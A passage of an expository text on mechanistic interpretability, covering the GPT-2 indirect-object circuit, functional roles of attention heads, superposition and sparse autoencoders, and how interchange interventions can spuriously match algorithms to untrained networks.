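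In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) searched exhaustively in language models by limiting the search to groups of 12 nodes, each of which has 4,096 subsets. One question had the answer "Scar", but required a model to first identify the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba. When Yavuz overwrote the 12 nodes with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is, the model answered "Simba".

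Across three models, this kind of intervention made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 questions. For 17 of them, either of two subsets with no nodes in common was enough to do this. Such pairs were more common when the model had been unsure of its original answer (13 of 15 questions) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. Pushing a model towards a different answer also shows less than computing the right one, as the XOR circuits did.

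Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that deleting nodes can mislead. Setting 12 selected nodes to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random nodes had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 nodes' activations with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect either. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these nodes, and there was no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

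Sun and Toneva have a method for testing whether two large models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task. They then take two variants of one model and one of the other, and check which pair has the most similar hidden activity, allowing for a linear transformation. If both models use the same algorithm, the two variants of one model should be no more similar to each other than to the variant of the other, and the score is near 1. If variants of the same model are always more similar, the score is 0.

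They tried this on six hand-coded algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on a single task. Earlier research suggested that the two families solve it with different circuits. The score averaged 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

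The method still requires someone to decide which parts of a model don't affect the task, which is again a problem when the circuit isn't unique. In the hand-built XOR network with the extra node, we can delete node 4 or node 6 without changing any answer, but not both. A researcher who found the circuit with node 4 would treat node 6 as irrelevant, and one who found the other circuit would treat node 4 as irrelevant, so they would compare different sets of variants.

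## Attention heads with assigned roles in GPT-2, and the choice of unit

The best-known circuit in a language model consists of attention heads, which are much larger than single nodes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. They gave each head a role, such as detecting a repeated name or suppressing it. GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use the circuit to test new methods. The circuit is also a good case for asking what gives part of a network its role, and whether heads are the right parts to give roles to.

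The model's task is to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. On average, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

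In the 2022 experiments, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time across 100,000 sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model. A stricter test may explain the difference, since the right name can be more probable than the other name but less probable than a word such as "the". The right name's average probability in the 2022 experiments was 49%.

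### What an attention head does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers contains 12 attention heads and a block of ordinary nodes called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP processes each token's list separately, while attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

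A head multiplies a token's list by learned weights to produce a query. It also produces a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. The head scores each of these tokens by multiplying the query by the token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. It converts the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Its output is the average of the values, weighted by the shares. Researchers say a head attends to a token if the token gets a large share.

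Suppose the first number in each key is 1 for a name and 0 for any other word, and the second is 1 for "John" and 0 for anything else. The keys are then (1, 0) for "Mary", (1, 1) for each "John" and (0, 0) for "store", and we can ignore the remaining words. If the query at the last word, "to", is (3, 0), every name scores 3 and "store" scores 0, so each name gets about a third of the attention. If an earlier head changes the query to (3, −2), "Mary" still scores 3 but each "John" scores only 1, so "Mary" gets 76% of the attention and each "John" gets 10%. If the values contain the names, the head's output mainly raises the score of "Mary" as the next word.

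### Twenty-six heads for one task

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm: find the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. They attributed these steps to 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted those 26 into seven classes. The "S" in one class's name stands for the subject, here "John".

| Class | Number of heads | Role in the example |
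|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, previous token and induction heads | 9 in all | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last word and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
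| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it sent for a sentence about three unrelated people. If the right name's lead shrank, the head had contributed to it. This identified the three name movers, which gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers skipped the attention step and passed names through the weights that produce a head's output. The same name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

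Next they patched the routes into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Without the usual signal from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The signal could contain the name "John" or the position where it first occurred. They reversed each one while preserving the other, and found that both matter but position matters more.

The heads that detect the repetition also convey mainly position. When the researchers altered only the position information in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads, the drop in the right name's lead was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Altering only the name information had less than 8% of that effect. The circuit mostly seems to mark a place in the sentence for the name movers to skip, rather than remove a name from a list as the three-step algorithm does.

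### Removing the main heads

To check whether they had missed any heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences about three unrelated people, which removes information about who is in the sentence but keeps what the sentences have in common. The right name's lead fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Eight other heads had taken over. Before the knockout, four of them had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied "John".

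The XOR network with an extra node had a similar redundancy, since either of two nodes was enough for the right answer. But both of those nodes did the same work even in the intact network, whereas some of GPT-2's backup heads changed what they did when the name movers were removed. Removing a part can therefore reveal a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use.

When the researchers knocked out every head outside the circuit, the right name's average lead was still 87% of its original size. But they kept the MLPs in this test, and the model couldn't do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer. So the 26 heads don't do the task alone. The researchers left the MLPs' contribution for future work.

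They also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have the same effect. This held when they removed randomly chosen heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap between circuit and model as large as 87% of the original lead. They acknowledged that the circuit failed this test.

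The average lead of a smaller circuit without the backup heads and negative name movers differed from the model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Judged by this difference alone, the smaller circuit would be the better choice, but removing random sets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

The role descriptions did help to predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating the right name should cause errors. The researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift of a bottle of milk. The model then rated the wrong name, "John", as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, it made this mistake only 0.4% of the time. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

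### Doubts about the 87%

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much the figure of 87% depends on the method. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of particular connections between heads, but tested it by knocking out whole heads. When Miller and colleagues knocked out connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100%. This means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so it probably leaves out something that weakens that preference.

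The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the right name's lead in two sentences is 4 and 0.5 in the whole model, and 2 and 1 in the circuit. If we average the leads first, the circuit recovers 1.5 out of 2.25, or 67%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure for their circuit. Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit does the task faithfully on average, but not for many individual sentences.

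They also argued that the choice of knockout partly defines the task. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't need to include the parts that compute it. Replacing the output with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must include those parts. Both methods are legitimate ways to study different questions about the model.

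A circuit's size depends on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce. According to *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a conventionally trained model needed 1,000 connections to recover 85% of its performance on the name task, 4,000 to recover 90% and 16,000 to recover 95%. A version trained to withstand adversarial inputs needed only 2,000 for 95%. These results suggest that the last few per cent of a behaviour can involve far more of a network than the rest, though the numbers may not carry over to GPT-2 small.

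Even a perfect score would not show that the heads have the roles assigned to them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its steps to match the model's internal steps. The 87% measures only behavioural faithfulness. The evidence for the steps comes from separate experiments on each class of heads. It is good for the name movers and weaker for the duplicate token and induction heads, for which Wang and colleagues listed several checks they had no time to do.

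### What gives a head its role

The description "suppresses the repeated name" might refer to a head's effect in these sentences, to its behaviour on all kinds of text, or to the reason training produced it. Philosophers of biology have debated a similar choice about organs. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood.

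On Cummins's view, the S-inhibition heads have their role because they help the model choose the right name, and patching is the right kind of evidence for it. The role is relative to that capacity, as the induction heads illustrate. Earlier research had identified induction heads as heads that continue repeated sequences. After "A B" and a later "A", they raise the score of "B". Wang and colleagues confirmed that the induction heads in their circuit did this on random tokens. In the name task, however, the circuit uses the heads' output to mark where "John" first occurred. Cummins can say that the heads have both roles, but we can't infer from either role what they do in another task.

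A part can also be necessary for a task without doing anything specific to it, as a power supply is necessary for every program on a computer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits of heads and MLPs for the name task and five others in five newer models. With one search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, and with a second method the difference was 5.4 points. In one model they examined closely, the few heads shared by all the circuits had general-purpose roles. They didn't study GPT-2 small, but their result means that a drop in performance is not enough to establish a role such as "suppresses the repeated name". We also need to know that removing the head does less damage on other tasks.

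Studying a head on all kinds of text would reveal more of its effects, but not which of them make up its role. A heart thumps as regularly as it pumps blood, but the thumping is only a side effect. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain the difference by history. On their view, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured parts of that kind, which for hearts is pumping blood. This view also allows for failure, because a malformed heart still has the function of pumping.

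A network's training history might give its parts functions, as evolutionary history does for the parts of organisms. Training adjusts weights by their effect on prediction error, so some effects of a head help to explain why it has the weights it does. The comparison with evolution is loose, because training usually adjusts one network rather than choosing among competing copies. Someone who defines functions by selection therefore has to count this kind of learning as selection. That seems reasonable, since the weights still depend on how well earlier versions of them worked.

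It is harder to say which effect training favoured. Sentences like those in the 15 templates must make up a tiny fraction of the ordinary text GPT-2 learned to predict, so a broader pattern of repetition probably shaped the S-inhibition heads. This task is even less likely to explain the weights of the negative name movers, because they lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss when the model makes a mistake.

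Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If a model gives "Mary" 98% and "John" 2%, the penalty is 0.02 when "Mary" is right and 3.91 when "John" is. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the penalties are 0.11 and 2.30. The less extreme probabilities give a lower average penalty if "John" is right more than about one time in twenty. A head that hinders the model in the name task could therefore exist because it helps in less predictable text.

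The two theories also differ over the backup heads. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. If they are right, taking over from missing heads is a selected function, and the backup heads have it even if nobody removes a name mover. If dropout had nothing to do with it, "backup" may only describe what the heads do in an experiment. Training the same model without dropout would help answer this question, which can't be settled by removing more heads from the finished model.

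Functions matter for representation because they determine what counts as an error. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about external things and so drive appropriate behaviour. In the passage where Mary had a good day, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This was correct if their function is to mark repeated names, since both names had occurred before, but attending to "Mary" was an error if their function is to mark the person who gives the drink.

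Researchers can't tell these functions apart using the original templates, because the giver is always the only repeated name. Philosophers discuss the same problem using frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things that are usually flies. Millikan holds that the frog's internal signal represents food, while Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, although both appeal to selection. With a network, researchers can at least construct sentences that separate the candidate functions. The attention to the second "Mary" suggests that "repeated name" describes these heads better than "giver".

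### Features that share nodes

An attention head may be too coarse a unit, since one head can carry more than one signal. The S-inhibition heads, for example, carry information about both a name and a position. Single nodes are finer, but Li and Subramani found that the nodes in a task's circuit vary greatly between examples. For a typical task, only about 4% of the nodes in one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples, compared with 89% for circuits of heads and MLPs. Removing a task's own circuit of nodes still harmed that task far more than removing another task's circuit, so the node circuits were specific to their tasks.

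Single nodes also often respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that Nelson Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022. It states that a network encodes more features than it has nodes by giving each feature a direction in activation space. With more directions than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles, so features interfere with one another. The interference stays small if only a few features are present at a time. In symbols, the list of activations x is

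x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is a feature's direction, each a is the strength of that feature, most of the a's are 0, and m is larger than the number of nodes.

Two nodes can hold three features this way. Suppose the features have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for text about cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for text in French and (−0.5, −0.87) for computer code. To read off a feature, a later node multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with 0. If the text is only about cats, the activations are (1, 0) and the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0. If the text is about cats and in French, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, weaker but still correct. If all three features are present, the activations cancel out and every reading is 0.

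Neither node has a simple meaning in this example, because the first responds to all three features and the second to both French and code. The features are easy to state once we know their directions. The idea resembles Shea's proposal that regions of activation space are the vehicles of content, except that features are directions and can combine.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a longer list of units called latents. Each latent has a direction, and the autoencoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

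(error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (sum of the latents' strengths).

The constant λ sets the strength of a training penalty on active latents, which keeps most of them at 0 for any given text. Researchers then label each latent by looking at the text that activates it. For the two-node example, an ideal autoencoder would have three latents, one each for cats, French and code.

If a model has a definite set of features, large enough autoencoders should all find the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The smaller ones missed information. In the autoencoder with 1,536 latents, 657 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the autoencoder with 768.

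Larger autoencoders can capture more features, but they also merge features. Suppose a model encodes three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. The penalty on active latents favours the larger set. Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions found by a large one. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words that begin with a capital E. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so many latents may not split so neatly.

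These disagreements could just reflect different levels of detail, as when one of two algorithms leaves out a step. But the penalty would favour a "blue square" latent even if the model's later layers always handled colour and shape separately. In that case, the search would have produced a latent that matches no step in the model. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose the autoencoder size that suits their purpose.

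Untrained networks provide another check. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models whose weights were still random. In many settings, the latents scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. A likely reason is that even random weights pass on some of the structure of the text, so a latent can respond to a recognisable kind of text although the model has learned nothing about it. (Sutter and colleagues applied a similar check to algorithms, by looking for one that solves the name task in models that were never trained.)

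The autoencoder can be partly random too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of its parts at, or kept them near, random values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used the latents to edit what a model says about a topic. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four common designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

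The artificial data were built to fit the superposition hypothesis, so the autoencoders' failure on them is not evidence against superposition. But because of that failure, finding latents with sensible labels is poor evidence that a network uses those features. Successful edits are better evidence in principle, but only if they work better than edits made with a partly random autoencoder.

### Units chosen by their effects

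An alternative is to choose directions by their effect on the model's output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated how a small change in a model's activations would affect its chance of producing each token in its vocabulary, at that point or later in the text. Averaging over a thousand prompts gave them one direction per token. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the "soccer" direction was strongly active just before the answer. When they swapped it for the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

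They also split the activation pattern for a concept into a combination of 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The word part made up only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct the whole pattern would mostly fit the remainder, which had little effect here.

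The directions come from effects on words, so we would expect them to affect the model's output. Suppressing them also impaired the model's more complex internal reasoning while leaving its writing fluent, which is more informative. The method is limited because it assigns directions only to single tokens and leaves at least 90% of the variance in a model's activations without any units. Many combinations of word directions can also produce the same activation, and the researchers had to choose how many directions to allow.

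Other researchers divide the weights instead of the activations. In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and only a few needed for any one input. Such components would suit the theory of selected functions, because training acts on weights, whereas activations change with each input. But favouring few and simple components could create artefacts, as the autoencoder's penalty does.

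Williams and colleagues question the search for one true decomposition and recommend judging the parts of a network by how well they support explanation, prediction and intervention. Biologists similarly study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. The recommendation is persuasive as long as the parts also have to outperform random ones. In GPT-2 small, for example, whole heads are convenient units for disrupting the name task. But we need smaller units to say what the S-inhibition heads represent, because the same heads carry both the position of the first "John" and the name itself, which have different effects.

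## Finding an algorithm in language models that were never trained

A method for finding algorithms in networks can be checked on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for the method to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and three co-authors applied this check to interchange interventions, which swap hidden activity between inputs. They matched an algorithm for choosing the right name at the end of a sentence to language models with random weights, and the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100%.

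The alignment map, the function that re-describes the activations before the swap, made the match possible. Most earlier searches allowed only rotations, but Sutter and his co-authors also allowed much more complicated functions. They proved that if the map can be any function, then under certain conditions, for any network and any algorithm for its task, some map will match the two.

### Five conditions

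The theorem covers swaps that use values from actual runs, which are the swaps researchers normally test. It has five conditions.

| Condition | Why the proof needs it | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends | There are always unused activation patterns | Inputs that vary continuously (text and digital images are fine) |
| Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer | The activations always identify the input | Networks that discard information |
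| In every layer, some activation pattern leads to each possible answer | The map can produce any answer by choosing a pattern | Models with words they can never output, which seem to be rare |
| The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with a node to spare in every layer | Each variable needs its own place | Networks that are very small compared with the algorithm |
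| The network does the task correctly | It must also agree with the algorithm when nobody intervenes | Untrained or weak networks |

The researchers proved that the second condition almost certainly holds for transformers, the kind of network behind language models, when their weights are random. It holds even though a node that replaces negative totals with zero can erase a difference between two inputs. Two different texts could produce identical activations only if some random weight took one exact value, and the probability of that is zero. There are infinitely many pairs of texts, but they can be put in a list, so the probability that any pair produces identical activations is at most the sum of those zeros, which is still zero. The proof does not account for the rounding that computers do.

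### How to build the map

A network that computes XOR from two inputs, a and b, illustrates the main step of the proof. The algorithm first computes "a or b", then outputs 1 if the result is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. The four combinations of input values produce four different activation patterns in a hidden layer, and the map assigns each pattern a pair of code numbers.

| a, b | Code numbers | a or b | Answer |
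|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first code number stands for the variable "a or b", and the second is a spare. Each number alone identifies the input, so we can look up the value of "a or b" from the first. The value is 0 if the first number is 1, and 1 if it is 2, 3 or 4.

Now suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0). In the algorithm, copying "a or b" from the source sets it to 0, which changes the answer from 1 to 0. In the network, copying the first code number changes the pair from (2, 2) to (1, 2). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We pick an unused activation pattern that makes the network answer 0.

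For each of the eleven other mixed pairs, such as (4, 2) and (3, 1), we pick another unused pattern that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The network and the algorithm then give the same answer for all sixteen combinations of base and source.

The full proof repeats this layer by layer for every variable in the algorithm. There are always unused patterns left because the inputs form a list, while the patterns that lead to a given answer fill a continuous region, which has more points than any list. The spare number records the base input for later layers. The construction never depends on how the network computes XOR. We could match a different algorithm by changing only our choices for the mixed pairs.

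### Sameness in an untrained network

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it by training. To test whether they could, the researchers returned to hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. After training, their networks, which had three hidden layers of 16 nodes, were right more than 99% of the time.

They compared three kinds of map. The first left the activations unchanged, so each variable had to correspond to a set of ordinary nodes. The second was a rotation, as in the original experiments. The third and most complex was a reversible neural network, with ten layers in the main comparison. For each algorithm, they used 1,280,000 swaps for training and 10,000 new ones for testing.

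With rotations as the maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted well in the first hidden layer and much worse in the third, as in the original study. With the reversible network as the map, it fitted almost perfectly in all three layers. The drop in the third layer therefore depends on which maps we allow, although it had looked like evidence about where the network combines its two comparisons.

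The researchers also tested networks with random weights, whose answers are no better than chance. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% in the first hidden layer in the best of five attempts, compared with about 50% by chance. As training went on, simpler maps also reached high scores.

The reversible network fitted two of the three algorithms almost perfectly. The third algorithm stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the last step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every map, including the reversible network. Geiger and colleagues say that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem says exist, which is true only of this third algorithm.

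Follow-up tests suggest why the search failed. No two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced the same activations, so the trained network had not lost the first object's identity. But it had squeezed together inputs that gave the same results for both comparisons. In the original inputs, the closest pairs with the same results were about twice as close together as the closest pairs with different results. In the first hidden layer, they were about 20 times closer. A map trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those swaps, while one trained on the full set never exceeded 55% on its training swaps. The reversible network could memorise a small set of cases, but it was probably too small for the complicated function in the proof.

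### The name task in Pythia models

The researchers then turned to the name task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. They intervened in the middle layer of four Pythia language models, with 31 million, 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. A typical sentence was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana".

Their algorithm is much simpler than the circuit in GPT-2. Its only intermediate variable is whether the names before the gap go A, B, A or A, B, B, where A is the first name to appear and B is the second. The answer is B in the first case and A in the second. The sentence about the mango has the order A, B, B, so the answer is "Juana". If we copy in the variable's value from a sentence with the order A, B, A, the answer changes to "Kristi".

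Only the two larger models learned the task. But when the map was a reversible network, the algorithm fitted all four models perfectly while their weights were random. After training, it still fitted the two smaller models, though less well. The researchers suggest that small models, late in training, confine their activations to a narrow range of directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

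They followed the largest model through its training. It began to do the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Nearly perfect, except for a dip at around step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

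During the dip, the model may have been predicting words mostly by how common they are, making little use of context. If so, its activations would have contained less information about the sentence than the random model's. With complex maps, a high score therefore seems to depend much more on whether the network preserves its input than on whether it has learned the task.

When the researchers trained the map on some names and tested it on others, the IIA on the new names was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names instead of detecting the order of names in general.

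### How a model that fails can pass

The theorem requires a network that does the task correctly, so it doesn't apply to the random models or the two smaller trained ones. Their high scores are still possible because IIA measures answers after a swap, and the map can set the activations to values that produce those answers.

Suppose the XOR network answers 0 for every input, but would answer 1 for some activation patterns that no input produces. We can still choose patterns for the twelve mixed pairs that give the algorithm's answers. In the other four pairs, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the network still answers 0, whatever map we choose. That answer is correct for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the network's IIA is 14 out of 16, or 88%.

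With more inputs, the network's own mistakes have almost no effect on IIA. A thousand inputs give a million pairs of base and source, and the base and source are the same input in only a thousand of them. A network that got every input wrong could therefore still have an IIA of 99.9%.

Reporting a network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA, as the researchers did, exposes these cases. It does not expose a network that does the task correctly using a different algorithm, which is the case the theorem covers.

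### A stronger argument than Putnam's

The match in the theorem appears to meet both demands that Chalmers made in reply to Putnam's rock argument. It holds for every input and every swap, and each variable has its own coordinate, which we can change without changing the others. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

In another way, the theorem claims less, because it doesn't apply to a rock, which produces no output. It is closer to Putnam's weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. Putnam's argument about the rock assumes that the rock never repeats a physical state, and the theorem similarly assumes that different inputs never produce the same activations. When all of a system's states are distinct, we can label them to match almost anything.

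But the map does most of the computation. To choose patterns for the twelve mixed pairs, we had to know the algorithm's answer for each. During a swap, the early layers provide a record of the two inputs, the map converts this record into a pattern that leads to the algorithm's answer, and the later layers produce that answer. The network never has to work out "a or b". It therefore seems more accurate to say that the network and the map together meet Chalmers's conditions.

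*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where a network represents each of the algorithm's variables. The theorem gives each variable a location, but only under a map that we built for the purpose. Peter Godfrey-Smith's requirement that grouped states be physically similar would exclude the code numbers, because the patterns for 2, 3 and 4 need not share anything except that "a or b" is 1.

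### Why only linear maps?

The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which form each new coordinate as a weighted sum of activations. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode information in linear subspaces, such as lines and planes in activation space. Much of the field relies on this assumption. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), sparse autoencoders and rotation-based searches both produce linear features, as does principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

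The non-linear representation dilemma is that if we allow only linear maps, we may miss information that a network encodes in some other way, but if we allow all maps, every algorithm fits. Sutter and his co-authors know of no principled way to choose a point in between.

One reason to favour linear maps is that each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. This makes linear encoding likely, but networks don't have to encode information linearly, because nodes also apply a non-linear function, and several layers together can extract information that no single weighted sum can.

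The small networks that learned to repeat sequences use a non-linear encoding, but for large language models, researchers disagree about what counts as non-linear. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites this as evidence against linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues count it as linear but multi-dimensional, because the circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. They knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable with a causal role had a non-linear encoding.

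The Pythia results also seem to support using linear maps, since rotations fitted the name algorithm only as the model learned the task. Sutter and his co-authors share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The IIA with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may contribute something the model lacks.

Researchers had a similar debate about probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may compute the property on its own, while a weak one may miss information that the network uses. Proposed solutions included controlling for how much a probe could memorise and reporting its complexity along with its accuracy, but researchers never agreed on one.

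### Spurious matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also find steps that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can connect two directions in activation space that are unrelated in the network's normal operation. One direction separates the inputs in some way, and the other changes the output.

For example, suppose a network that does addition contains two numbers, c and t. The number c is 1 when a sum has a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but no later node uses it. The number t is normally 0, but the network's answer goes up by 10 if t rises above 1.5 and down by 10 if t falls below −1.5. The network does its carrying somewhere else.

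A linear map can re-describe (c, t) as (c, t − c). Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which has none. The map turns the base from (1, 0) into (1, −1) and the source from (−1, 0) into (−1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (−1, −1), which converts back to c = −1 and t = −2. The network's answer falls from 91 to 81, exactly the result of leaving out the carry. The reverse swap raises the answer to 18 + 11 from 29 to 39, as the carrying algorithm also predicts. So every swap succeeds, although the network never uses c.

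A rotation that swaps one coordinate would fail here because it can move t by at most 1. But the researchers proved that, under stricter conditions, rotations can also find such spurious matches, which they call parasite features.

Sutter and colleagues then looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Earlier researchers had failed to find one with rotations, but Sutter and colleagues found one with a map only slightly more flexible, a rotation followed by a linear step on two coordinates.

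To test whether the model used these two dimensions for addition, the researchers removed them. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for both the intact model and a model with two random dimensions removed. The same carry signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry never does. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the missing dimensions, as the backup heads did in GPT-2, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model never uses them.

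Another experiment tested Pythia 1B for a rule that no competent model should follow, which makes the verb plural if the subject is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". It found a match, and swaps strongly affected whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. For the ordinary rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also changed the verb. For the spurious rule and the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

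This geometric check is useful, but it relies on causal independence, which is hard to define. A match is parasitic only if the two directions are causally independent in the network, and the researchers give sufficient conditions for independence rather than a full definition. A subject's gender clearly has nothing to do with whether an English verb is plural, but a carry does affect the tens digit, so the verdict on Llama depends more on the geometry and the removal experiment.

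### Predicting what the network will do

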